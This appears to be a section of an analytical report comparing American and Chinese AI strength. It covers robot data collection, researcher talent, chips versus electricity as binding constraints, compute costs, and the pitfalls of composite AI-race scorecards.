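Prices have fallen as this argument predicts. The average price of a humanoid dropped from around $37,000 to just under $30,000 in a year, according to IDC's figures. The price of Leju Robotics' full-size Kuavo fell by 26 percent in 2025 to about $46,000. Mass production probably explains some of this, but so do subsidies, fierce competition and sales of smaller robots. For comparison, Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that the parts alone for a version of Tesla's Optimus cost $50,000 to $60,000 at low volume.

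The evidence that deployment produces useful data is weaker. A robot's model has to turn camera images into movements, and the internet has far fewer examples of this than of written text. China therefore collects much of its data in special centres. The Standard reports that at the largest, in Beijing, each robot has its own trainer, who guides its movements by remote control while the system records data such as its joint angles. This is paid data collection, and it doesn't depend on customers finding the robots useful.

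Collecting this data is also slow. At Liuzhou, an experienced trainer gets one usable movement in about 50 attempts, and a novice one in 300. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that even hundreds of people would need a long time to collect enough data this way. He added that China is also trying simulations and collecting data from robots on the job.

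Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, cites industry estimates that developers have about 500,000 hours of good training data and need 100 million. He doubts that money or a large number of robots can close the gap quickly. But if each robot recorded 2,000 useful hours a year, about 50,000 robots could supply the missing data in one year, and Counterpoint expects that many humanoids to ship worldwide in 2026. Useful hours are hard to get, however, because a robot that repeats the same task, such as performing a dance or sorting identical boxes, soon records little that is new.

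The last part of the argument, that more data makes robots better at work, has even less direct evidence. Reuters found that a robot may do a task correctly at one workstation and fail when the lighting, the angle or the object changes. The robots have improved quickly in other ways. At a competition in Beijing in August 2026, one ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record. But running depends mostly on motors and balance, while factory work often requires handling objects that are never in quite the same place.

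Humanoid robots at the car brand Zeekr show how deployment and development can support each other. After training in Zeekr's factory, the robots went back to the laboratory for adjustments and then returned to the factory. Having a factory willing to take part helped the developers find problems, but engineers still had to make the improvements. China has many such factories and engineers, so it may learn faster even if the process never becomes automatic.

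American companies may keep an advantage in robot software. Chan Ho-Him reports that by some measures the United States leads in AI for robots' "brains", while China leads in hardware, mass production and gathering data. In July 2026 the Trump administration banned imports of new Chinese humanoid robots, which closes one market to Chinese companies but also deprives American researchers of cheap robots for developing software. At that month's RoboCup, an international robot football competition, almost all the humanoid teams used Chinese robots.

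### Engineers and researchers

China's universities produced about 3.6 million graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2020, compared with about 820,000 in the United States, by CSET's count. China has over four times as many people, so the two countries produce about the same number of these graduates per person. The total still matters for industry, since a country with more factories needs more people to run them. Robots that need retraining for each task add to the demand for engineers.

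Such comparisons depend heavily on who counts as an engineer. In the early 2000s, American newspapers often reported that China trained 600,000 engineers a year and the United States 70,000. Researchers at Duke University found in 2005 that the Chinese figure included people with two- or three-year diplomas. When they counted only bachelor's degrees in engineering and computing in both countries, China had about 350,000 and the United States about 137,000, which reduced China's lead from almost ninefold to less than threefold.

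Doctorates are easier to compare. CSET projected in 2021 that China would award more than 77,000 science and engineering doctorates in 2025, and the United States about 40,000. If foreign students were excluded from the American total, China would award more than three times as many. Whether to exclude them depends on whether they stay, because graduates who take jobs in the United States, including Chinese ones, add to the American workforce.

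Many have done so. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2024, studied researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022 and treated them as roughly the top fifth of the field. The table shows where they earned their first degrees and where they worked.

| Top AI researchers, 2022 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Took first degree there | 47% | 18% |
| Worked there | 28% | 42% |

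At American institutions, 38 percent of researchers had a first degree from China, compared with 37 percent who had one from the United States. The American lead in top talent therefore depended partly on people who grew up in China.

The United States was further ahead among the top 2 percent of researchers, with 57 percent working there and 12 percent in China. CFR's more recent figures put China slightly ahead among top researchers. This suggests that China has gained since 2022, though CFR may define "top" differently. Both sets may also miss important people, because companies such as OpenAI publish less of their work than universities do.

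DeepSeek shows that China no longer needs to send its researchers abroad to train them. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers, including the one on its R1 model. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever had an American affiliation. American visa policy could not have attracted people who never applied to come, though better offers might have. DeepSeek is known for hiring recent graduates of Chinese universities, so other companies may rely more on researchers returning from abroad.

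Chinese AI researchers who have already settled in the United States mostly stay. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still there in 2025. They started their careers there before the latest restrictions, so their choices are weak evidence of what today's students will do.

About 266,000 Chinese students studied in the United States in the 2024–25 academic year, down from 373,000 five years earlier. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government would "aggressively" revoke some Chinese students' visas, including those of students in critical fields, though Trump later said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. Since February 2026 the lottery for these visas has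 also favoured higher-paid jobs.

An AI company that pays its researchers millions of dollars can easily afford the fee, but a start-up or university may not be able to. New graduates are also less likely than senior staff to win the lottery. The changes could therefore have little effect on American laboratories now but leave them with fewer researchers to hire in ten years.

In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which young foreign graduates in science and technology can apply for without a job offer. The language barrier and a shortage of graduate jobs in China may limit its appeal. China probably has more to gain from persuading its own students to stay or return.

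### The "AI Plus" plan

"AI Plus" is the Chinese government's plan to spread AI through the economy, which would put the country's factories and engineers to use. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025. The plan covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets adoption targets for AI agents and new kinds of smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

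These targets are hard to check because the plan doesn't clearly define adoption. A factory where one manager uses a chatbot and a factory where AI controls the production line could both count. Surveys of public use already give different results. China's internet information centre reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, more than a third of the population, while one survey that CSIS cites found less than half that rate among working-age people.

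The government has set more specific goals for robots. Its industry ministry and the regulator of state-owned companies are asking ten provinces to find at least 20 sites each where humanoids and other AI systems can train on real work. The two agencies want the capacity to deploy robots on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026. The IFR reports that the new five-year plan, which runs to 2030, also directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of growth.

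The programme could give developers training data from varied workplaces, which they now lack. It could also produce more robots that only state-backed buyers want, because officials can meet a deployment target without making factories more productive. Comparing output per worker at the sites before and after the robots arrive would measure success better than counting robots.

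## Can a surplus of one input make up for a shortage of another?

China's surplus of electricity lets it run less energy-efficient chips, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips. The American shortage of grid power is easier to work around, because companies can buy gas turbines and newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

### Two production rules and the O-ring

Suppose a country's chips could deliver C units of compute with enough power, and its power supply could run P units with enough chips. The country's actual compute is min(C, P), the smaller of the two. Economists call such inputs perfect complements. If C is 100 and P is 300, the country gets 100 units. Doubling the power supply would add nothing, while 10 percent more chips would raise the total to 110. Chips are therefore the binding constraint, the input whose shortage limits output.

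Other inputs can partly replace each other. For these, economists often use a constant-elasticity formula, which Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply to AI research:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is output, and the two inputs here are K, compute for experiments, and L, researchers' labour. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much K matters. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory minimising its costs will use σ percent more compute per researcher.

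The table shows what happens when K stays at 1, L grows and the two inputs have equal weight.

| Units of L | Output if σ is near 0 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0 | 30 |

When σ is near zero, the formula gives the same result as min(K, L). At 0.5, extra L raises output a little, but never above 2. A large enough surplus of one input can make up for any shortage of the other only when σ is at least 1.

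Both rules treat every unit of an input as identical. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, lets quality vary. In his model, a product requires several tasks, and a worker's skill is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. Expected output depends on all the skills multiplied together. Ten workers who each preserve 99 percent of the value deliver about 90 percent of it. If one of them drops to 50 percent, the team delivers about 46 percent, and making the other nine perfect would raise that to only 50 percent.

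The same logic applies to stacking processor dies, because one bad die ruins the stack. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of small phone dies work, about half of two-die stacks will. For the largest dies, of which only 12 percent would work, about 1 percent of two-die stacks would. A manufacturer could throw away the failures and keep trying, but unless it could find the bad dies before stacking, it would need about 70 attempts for each good stack of the largest dies.

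### Could China match Nvidia with Huawei chips?

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power, which runs the computing equipment but not the cooling. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At this rate, the 23 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia will make in 2026 would need about 48 gigawatts of IT power, less than a tenth of the 543 gigawatts of generating capacity that China added in 2025.

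China couldn't get the chips, though. Huawei's 2026 chips average 0.59 times the computing power of an H100, so matching Nvidia would take about 39 million of them, 26 times as many as Huawei will make this year.

The power estimate is optimistic. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to IT power, according to Epoch AI, which raises the requirement to between 58 and 72 gigawatts. And most of China's new capacity is wind and solar, which will deliver only about 71 gigawatts on average.

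The calculation also mixes generations of chips. Horinger uses the Ascend 910B and 910C, while half of Huawei's 2026 chips are 950PRs. A new building at Horinger, due in early 2028, will probably use the Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI expects the building to add about 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 megawatts, or roughly 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, matching Nvidia would take 84 gigawatts before cooling and up to 126 gigawatts with cooling. China's new wind, solar, coal and gas plants from 2025 could in principle supply that much if nobody else needed it. Huawei would still need 30 million chips to match Nvidia if it made only 910Cs, each equal to about 0.77 of an H100. That is 20 times its total output in 2026.

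China's new wind and solar plants alone could run about 25 million H100-equivalents at Horinger's current rate, allowing for cooling. But Huawei's 2026 chips provide 880,000, so that is China's total under the min(C, P) rule.

Plentiful power makes up for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of them. The Tom's Hardware article *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares Huawei's 384-chip system with a 72-chip Nvidia rack. Huawei's system delivers about 1.7 times as much compute but uses nearly four times as much power. A customer with electricity to spare can accept the higher power use, as long as Huawei can deliver enough systems.

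Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, uses power much more efficiently than Horinger. The table compares the two in August 2026, with the American figures from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 170 megawatts | 946 megawatts |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 480 | 1,180 |
| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
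| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

Horinger has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its compute. The cost estimates are much less informative, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses an assumed cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power at every site, whatever chips it contains. Horinger's higher cost per H100-equivalent therefore reflects only its greater use of power per unit of compute, not what Huawei paid.

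### What compute costs in each country

*How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, models the cost of a 400-megawatt data centre that runs for three years. It compares three cases: an American site with Nvidia's GB200 racks, a Chinese site with Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, and a Chinese site with Nvidia's H200.

In each case, the author sets aside power for cooling and ordinary processors, then allots the remaining 312 megawatts to AI chips. Because these chips often wait for data, the author estimates their usable speed from memory bandwidth, assuming 200 calculations for each byte read. The totals and costs per petaflop below follow from the article's figures.

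| | US, GB200 | China, CloudMatrix | China, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $4.0 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| AI hardware | $5.6 billion | $4.2 billion | $13.8 billion |
| Electricity and staff | $0.8 billion | $0.4 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Total | $10.4 billion | $6.9 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Usable petaflops | 248,000 | 128,000 | 227,000 |
| Cost per petaflop | $42,000 | $54,000 | $73,000 |

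The Huawei data centre costs a third less than the American one but does about half as much computing, so each petaflop costs about 30 percent more. Cheap electricity hardly helps, since even free electricity would leave Huawei's cost per petaflop 23 percent higher. At the prices the article assumes, 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in China and 9 in the United States, the Huawei site spends more on electricity for each petaflop because its chips use nearly twice as much power per petaflop.

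The article concludes that H200s would bring China close to the American level of computing per dollar, but its own numbers don't support this. In its estimates, the H200 site comes close to the American site in total computing but costs about 75 percent more per petaflop. That assumes a server with eight H200s costs $450,000. At $322,500, the bottom of the article's price range, the H200 site would still cost about 35 percent more per petaflop. A Chinese company might buy H200s anyway, since its main problem is getting chips at all. Filling the Huawei site would take about 200,000 Ascend 910Cs, nearly half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

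The American cost advantage also depends on what Nvidia charges. The article assumes $2.6 million for a GB200 rack. If the price were about $4 million, the American and Huawei sites would cost the same per petaflop. A reader on ChinaTalk objected that the American total comes to only $26 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cites $40 billion to $60 billion. The author replied that the estimate leaves out taxes and permits, but that Huang's number may be too high. The American site would still be cheaper per petaflop than the Huawei one at $30 billion per gigawatt, the figure Epoch AI uses, but not at $40 billion.

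Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, calculate that Huawei's Ascend 910B matched Nvidia's H100 in performance per dollar in 2022, because it was about a third as fast and cost about a third as much. Chinese developers still relied mainly on Nvidia because Huawei's output was low and its software was immature.

### Better algorithms instead of more compute

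Better software can replace a lot of hardware. Epoch AI cites tests of two programs that run AI models on the same type of Nvidia rack. One produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of words) per second per chip, and the other produced 9,228. For a company using the slower program, switching would be like having nearly five times as many chips for that work.

But software is easy to copy. If American companies have seven times as much compute as Chinese ones and both adopt a method that doubles what each chip can do, the ratio is still seven to one. New methods that need less memory bandwidth would ease Huawei's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but as Epoch AI points out, they would help Nvidia too. New methods help China catch up only while its developers have them and their American rivals don't.

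It is also unclear how fast algorithms are improving. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that existing estimates differ by a factor of ten.

Developers need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether more researchers could make up for fewer experiments. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If researchers and compute are easy to swap, the laboratories should have moved strongly towards compute.

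Whitfill and Wu's basic model gives a σ of 2.58, which would mean that researchers can readily replace compute. Their second model, which accounts for experiments needing more compute as the best models get larger, gives a σ of about −0.1. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that researchers can't replace compute at all. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every laboratory's research compute was always a third of its training compute. The data can't settle which model is right. If the second is right, China's shortage of chips also slows the search for algorithms that would help it manage with fewer chips.

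### Money for power, and engineers for elite researchers

American companies can often pay to avoid waiting for the grid, but they still face legal risk. The owner of Colossus 2 installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, and the data firm Cleanview counted 59 of them in satellite images from May 2026. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and two environmental groups sued in April, alleging that the company was running turbines without permits, and in May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut them down. The company replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

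Chinese companies can't use extra capital to solve their chip shortage, at least not legally or at the same scale. The ChinaTalk article reports that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, cut its capital spending by 25 percent in a year because it couldn't get enough chips. Chips and capital are complements here, so the chip shortage left some capital unused.

Whether many engineers can replace a few elite researchers depends on the work. Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* distinguishes jobs like those in Kremer's model from "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers can do as much as one excellent one. Guiding robots through movements to record training data is probably close to foolproof, so China's large workforce helps there. Adapting software to a new chip is in between. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and other customers to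 move their programs from Nvidia chips to its own, but DeepSeek's failed R2 run shows that extra engineers aren't always enough.

Deciding which idea deserves an expensive training run looks more like an O-ring job. Tadepalli notes that the standard economic model of research implies enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He considers this implausible and builds a model in which research tasks are complements. His model rests on a judgement about how research works, not a measurement, but it fits the very high pay that AI companies offer a few people. China's large pool of engineers can still help in the long run, because some graduates will become elite researchers.

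AI may make compute a better substitute for human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, if AI could do half of all research tasks, unlimited compute would raise research output at most about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit would be more than 350-fold. The country with more chips could run more AI researchers, so America's lead in compute could make up for a shortage of human ones.

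### How the binding constraint could move by 2030

China's binding constraint is now high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. As the constraint shifts from memory to Huawei's slower processors, Huawei could put more processing silicon with each gigabyte of memory. It would then need more wafers from SMIC, whose output could become the next constraint.

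American chip exports could ease China's shortage of computing power much faster than its own production could. In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

Electricity probably won't limit China even if its chip production grows very quickly. Epoch AI's very optimistic scenario for 2030 includes 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents. If each used as much power as in Horinger's planned 950DT building, they would need 44 to 66 gigawatts in total, before cooling. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030, according to Fortune (2026).

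In the United States, power, chips and money are all close to being the binding constraint, and which one binds can differ by site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system in June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, and expected power to be the hardest to get. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects American power projects to support training runs of about 10 gigawatts, so energy will probably not stop the growth of compute before the end of the decade.

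Construction since then supports the optimists. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Colossus 2 now has 1,246 megawatts of IT power. If the trend continued, the largest site would reach 9 gigawatts around spring 2029, about a year earlier than the 2025 projection. But the trend may well not continue, because each doubling needs more turbines, transformers and local consent than the last.

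More efficient chips also reduce the need for power. Compute at the largest site has doubled every seven months, faster than its power has grown, so each megawatt now supports more compute. Nvidia claims its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation. Real gains may be smaller, but a company with a fixed grid connection could still get much more compute by replacing its chips. China can do less of this because it can't buy or make the most efficient chips.

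Money could become the main American constraint if AI revenue grows more slowly than AI spending. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which would force them to borrow or draw on savings. In an August study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That could change by 2030, when a single leading system may cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

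The most abrupt change would come from a war or blockade that stopped production in Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's processors. American companies would soon be short of chips, and extra power plants would do little to help them.

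## Can the separate leads be added into one score?

Banks, universities and a Chinese government institute have tried to combine the separate leads into one score. Most put the United States first, but the result depends on which inputs they count and how they weight them. A total can also mislead, because a country can score highly while lacking an input it can't do without.

### What the scorecards count

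*Who is leading the global AI race?* (Zentner, 2026), written for the bank Morgan Stanley in March, scored the two countries on six factors. The scores add up to 25 for the United States and 22 for China. In December a nine-factor chart from the same bank reportedly added up to 73 for China and 72 for the United States. The two charts use different lists of factors, so they don't show that China overtook the United States in nine months.

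Other scorecards put the United States ahead by more. *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) compares the countries on seven dimensions. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes Stanford University's index, which covers 36 countries. China's official index, compiled by a government research institute with Peking University, also ranks the United States first, as 刘 (2026) reports in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*. JPMorganChase judges seven dimensions without giving points and finds a "meaningful overall lead" for the United States.

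| Scorecard | What it combines | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, December 2026 (reported) | 9 factors | 72 | 73 |
| Zentner | 6 factors | 25 | 22 |
| Li and Yin | 7 dimensions | 68.1 | 59.4 |
| Fattorini and colleagues, 2023 data | 42 indicators | 70.1 | 40.2 |
| 刘, 2025 data | 41 indicators | 78.4 | 60.5 |

Each row has its own scale, so a score of 70 in one row doesn't mean the same as 70 in another.

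Zentner's factors are talent, government policy, private investment, models, supply chains and "scaling capacity", which combines electricity, data centres and computing power. China gets 4 points for scaling capacity and the United States 3.5, although Zentner notes that the United States has over 60 percent of the world's data-centre capacity and better access to advanced chips. Adding up the six scores gives every factor the same weight.

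Li and Yin weight research and industry at 20 percent each, technical performance and talent at 15 percent each, and science, policy and social impact at 10 percent each. China leads only on social impact, which measures how widely people and businesses use AI. Li and Yin cite China's many industrial robots as one reason.

Stanford's index gives the most weight to research (29 percent), the economy (23 percent) and infrastructure (17 percent). Policy, education, public opinion, responsible AI and diversity make up the rest. None of its 42 indicators measures electricity or robots. Its infrastructure score comes from supercomputers, exports of semiconductor parts and internet speed.

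JPMorganChase covers policy, hardware, models, finance, energy, social and economic effects, and military and security uses. It gives energy its own category but groups robots with chips under hardware. Because it calls hardware the clearest American advantage, China's lead in robots has little effect on the overall assessment.

### How each step affects the ranking

To build a composite index, researchers choose indicators, convert them to a common scale, give each a weight and add up the results.

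The choice of indicators can decide the winner. Suppose Zentner had added manufacturing, industrial robots and engineers to her six factors, and had given China 5 points and the United States 3.5 on each new factor. China would have won by 37 to 35.5. Adjusting for population can also change the winner. In Stanford's per-person ranking for 2023, Luxembourg comes first and the United States third.

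The common scale determines how much a large lead counts. Stanford gives the highest country 100 points for each indicator and the lowest zero, and places the others in proportion:

score = 100 × (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

In 2023 private investment in AI was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China. On a linear scale, if the lowest country had almost none, the United States would score 100 and China about 12. But an index could use logarithms, so that each doubling of investment adds the same number of points. The United Nations' Human Development Index treats income this way because extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. If $10 million counted as zero, China would score about 76. Stanford's scores depend on the highest and lowest countries. Li and Yin avoid this by fixing the top and bottom of each scale in advance, but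 they still have to choose those points.

Weights are mostly a matter of judgement. Four senior members of Stanford's team each gave every indicator and group of indicators a weight from 0 to 10, and the index uses the median. They considered education relatively important but gave it a low weight because the data covered some countries much better than others. A low weight in this index can therefore mean either that a subject matters little or that its data are poor.

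Multiplying each indicator's weight by its group's weight gives its share of the total.

| Stanford indicator | Share of total score |
|---|---|
| AI laws passed | 4.4% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 3.7% |
| Notable AI models | 3.7% |
| Private investment in AI | 3.6% |

Passing AI laws therefore counts for more than attracting investment, and internet speed counts for as much as producing notable models. Few people asking whether China or the United States leads in AI would choose these weights.

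A change in an index's method can also make a country's position appear to change. Stanford's next edition used data for 2024 and cut the number of indicators from 42 to 23, according to AI Spectrum India. Aigazine reports scores of 78.6 for the United States and 37.0 for China, which would widen the gap from about 30 points to 42. In China's official index, the gap shrank from 22 points to 20 over the same year. Stanford's new method may partly explain why China fell further behind in one index and narrowed the gap in the other.

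### Two sets of weights, two winners

A simple index of chips, electricity and robots shows how the choice of weights can reverse a ranking. For each input, the leader gets 100 points and the other gets a proportional score. For example, American data centres have received about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese ones since 2022, so China gets 14 points for chips.

| Input | United States | China |
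|---|---|---|
| Chips (compute received since 2022) | 100 | 14 |
| Electricity (generated in 2025) | 43 | 100 |
| Industrial robots (installed in 2025) | 11 | 100 |

Someone who mainly wants to know which country can train the best models might give chips 60 percent of the weight, electricity 30 percent and robots 10 percent. Someone more interested in factories might give chips 20 percent, electricity 30 percent and robots 50 percent.

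| Purpose | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training models (60/30/10) | 74 | 48 |
| Using AI in factories (20/30/50) | 38 | 83 |

Both sets of weights are reasonable, but they produce opposite rankings from the same data. Equal weights would put China ahead by 71 to 51. If electricity and robots are weighted equally, the United States leads only when chips get more than about 46 percent of the total weight.

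The American lead in any such index is the sum, over all inputs, of

weight × (US score − Chinese score)

A combined score ranks the two countries the same way whatever the weights only if one country is ahead on every input. If each is ahead on at least one, either can come first, because enough weight on an input where it leads will outweigh all the others.

The United States leads on six of the seven dimensions in Li and Yin's index. China would overtake it overall only if the weight on social impact rose from 10 percent to about 31 percent and the other weights shrank in proportion. That is a big change, but not an absurd one for someone who thinks AI matters mainly through its use. In China's official index, China comes second on all five dimensions. If the United States comes first on all five, changing the weights can't put China ahead.

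Measuring per person would also change the simple index. China has over four times as many people as the United States, so the United States would lead in electricity as well as chips. China would still lead in robots, because it installs about nine times as many. Equal weights would favour the United States, by about 82 to 53, but enough weight on robots would still put China first. Measuring per person makes sense for comparing how intensively two economies use technology, but totals are more useful for comparing how much AI each country can build.

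### Why adding fails when one input limits the rest

Adding the leads into one score assumes that a gain in one input can always make up for a loss in another. Chips and electricity don't work this way, because a data centre needs both and the scarcer one limits its output.

Suppose Country A has enough chips for 100 units of compute but enough power for only 20, while Country B has enough of both for 50.

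| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100 | 50 |
| Power | 20 | 50 |
| Average score | 60 | 50 |
| Compute it can run | 20 | 50 |

The average puts A ahead, although B can run two and a half times as much compute. If A doubled its stock of chips, its average would rise to 110, but its compute would stay at 20. China has the opposite imbalance. It already has more than enough power for its AI chips, so each new power plant would raise its score in an index that included electricity, but not the amount of compute it can run.

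Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, build this kind of limit into a model of how countries develop AI. A country with plenty of AI chips grows quickly until it runs short of electricity or water for its data centres. The shortage leads to investment, but growth can stall until the new supply arrives. The model is a diagram of causes and effects without numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how severe such shortages will be. Clancy and Naugle propose measuring a country's power in AI by the compute it can use and the number of frontier models it has, which avoids having to add up chips, electricity and water.

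Another option is the geometric mean, which for two inputs is the square root of their product. This gives about 45 for Country A and 50 for Country B, which is the right order. The Human Development Index switched to a geometric mean in 2010 so that a high score in one area would no longer fully make up for a low score in another. But A can still make up for its lack of power in the score by buying more chips. With 200 units of chips, A would score 63 and overtake B without running any more compute.

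Adding is easier to defend when the results can be achieved separately. A country can train a good model without many robots, and a factory can run robots with a model from abroad. Someone who cares about both results could estimate each from the inputs it requires, then add the estimates, weighted by how much each result matters.

### What the study of national power adds

Political scientists had the same difficulty measuring the power of whole countries. The best-known attempt is the Composite Index of National Capability, which J. David Singer and his colleagues developed for research on war. It averages a country's shares of the world's population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy use, military spending and military personnel.

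The index gives all six components equal weight, and several favour countries with large populations or a lot of heavy industry. In 2007 it gave China about 20 percent of the world's capability and the United States about 14 percent, although the American economy was then about four times as large as China's at market exchange rates.

Chinese researchers have developed indices of "comprehensive national power" since the 1980s, and the term entered official documents in 1992. These indices usually cover more than Singer's. One version has 23 indicators in eight categories, including knowledge, government and culture as well as military and economic resources. Several Chinese institutes calculate national power with different methods, so Chinese officials have no single agreed score. A longer list covers more of what makes a country powerful but requires more judgements about how to compare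 things as different as culture and steel.

Michael Beckley, an American political scientist, criticised such measures in *The Power of Nations* (2018) for counting gross resources, or everything a country has. He argued that net resources matter more: what is left after a country has paid to feed, govern and protect its people. Nineteenth-century China had one of the world's largest economies but lost wars to much smaller countries, partly because most of its output went on keeping its population alive.

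Beckley's rough measure of net resources multiplies a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, by its GDP per person. If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times as many people, the more populous country gets a quarter of the other's score. Beckley found that this measure predicted the winners of past wars and disputes better than GDP alone or Singer's index. But Beckley also chose weights, by giving total output and output per person equal importance.

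Applied to AI, Beckley's argument suggests comparing the resources each country can spare. For electricity, that means unused capacity rather than total generation, and China still does well on this measure. Its lead in engineers might shrink more, since its factories already employ so many of them.

David Baldwin, another American political scientist, raised a deeper objection in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979). He argued that resources give a country power only over particular people and for particular purposes. Asking which country has the most power resources in general is like asking whether a hand of cards is good without naming the game, since a hand that wins at poker may be useless at bridge.

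On this view, the two sets of weights in the chips, electricity and robots example apply to different contests, and no average of them would give the true ranking. Rare earths are an even clearer case because they do little to help China train a better model, but restricting their export can hurt foreign manufacturers. Stanford's index has no indicator for rare earths, so it would not measure this source of pressure.

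### What composite scores are good for

The best defence of composite scores is that people will make overall comparisons anyway. An official who says the United States is ahead in AI has already decided which inputs matter most, usually without saying so. An index with published weights lets others see and test such decisions. The *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, lets users set their own weights. HAI also presents the tool as a guide to the indicators that matter for policy.

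Combining indicators also reduces error when they all measure roughly the same thing. A single test may happen to suit a particular AI model, but an average over many tests is harder to distort. Averaging works well for measuring models' general ability, but less well for a mixture of electricity, laws and research papers, because an error in one has nothing to do with the others and there is no single quantity to estimate.

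Scores are more reliable for large gaps than for small ones. Stanford's 2023 index put Britain third with 27 points, 13 behind China, and China's official index put the third country more than 20 points behind China. No third country is close in either index, even though the two come from rival countries and use different indicators. Only 9 points separated third place from tenth in Stanford's ranking, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that small changes in weights could reorder countries so close together. China's one-point lead in Morgan Stanley's reported chart deserves even more caution.

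An index can also track change if its method stays the same. The American lead in China's official index fell from 22.0 points in 2023 to 18.0 in 2025. A government that looked only at this total would miss that the gap widened in venture capital, even as it narrowed by over 10 points on several other indicators, including influential machine-learning models and activity in open-source projects.

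## Which country is behind, and does uncertainty about that matter?

China is behind in building the most capable AI, and the United States is behind in the manufacturing that could turn AI into industrial strength. Surveys disagree about which country uses AI more widely. Uncertainty about who is ahead can make both countries more careful, but it can also make them race harder and leave them less willing to compromise.

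### Three goals with different rankings

| Goal | Inputs that matter most | Who is behind |
|---|---|---|
| Building a transformative system first | Advanced chips, capital, elite researchers | China |
| Using AI most widely and productively | Cloud computing, engineers, trained staff | Unclear |
| Industrial and military strength | Factories, robots, electricity, good models | United States in industry, unclear in military use |

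A transformative system is AI that would change the economy or the balance of power about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Which country uses AI more depends on the survey. CSIS cites one from July 2024 in which 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, compared with 65 percent of American ones, though slightly more American organisations had fully implemented it. In a McKinsey survey from March 2025, the rates were almost equal, at 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. In Microsoft's later survey, a larger share of working-age people used AI in the United States than in China, but the percentages imply about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States.

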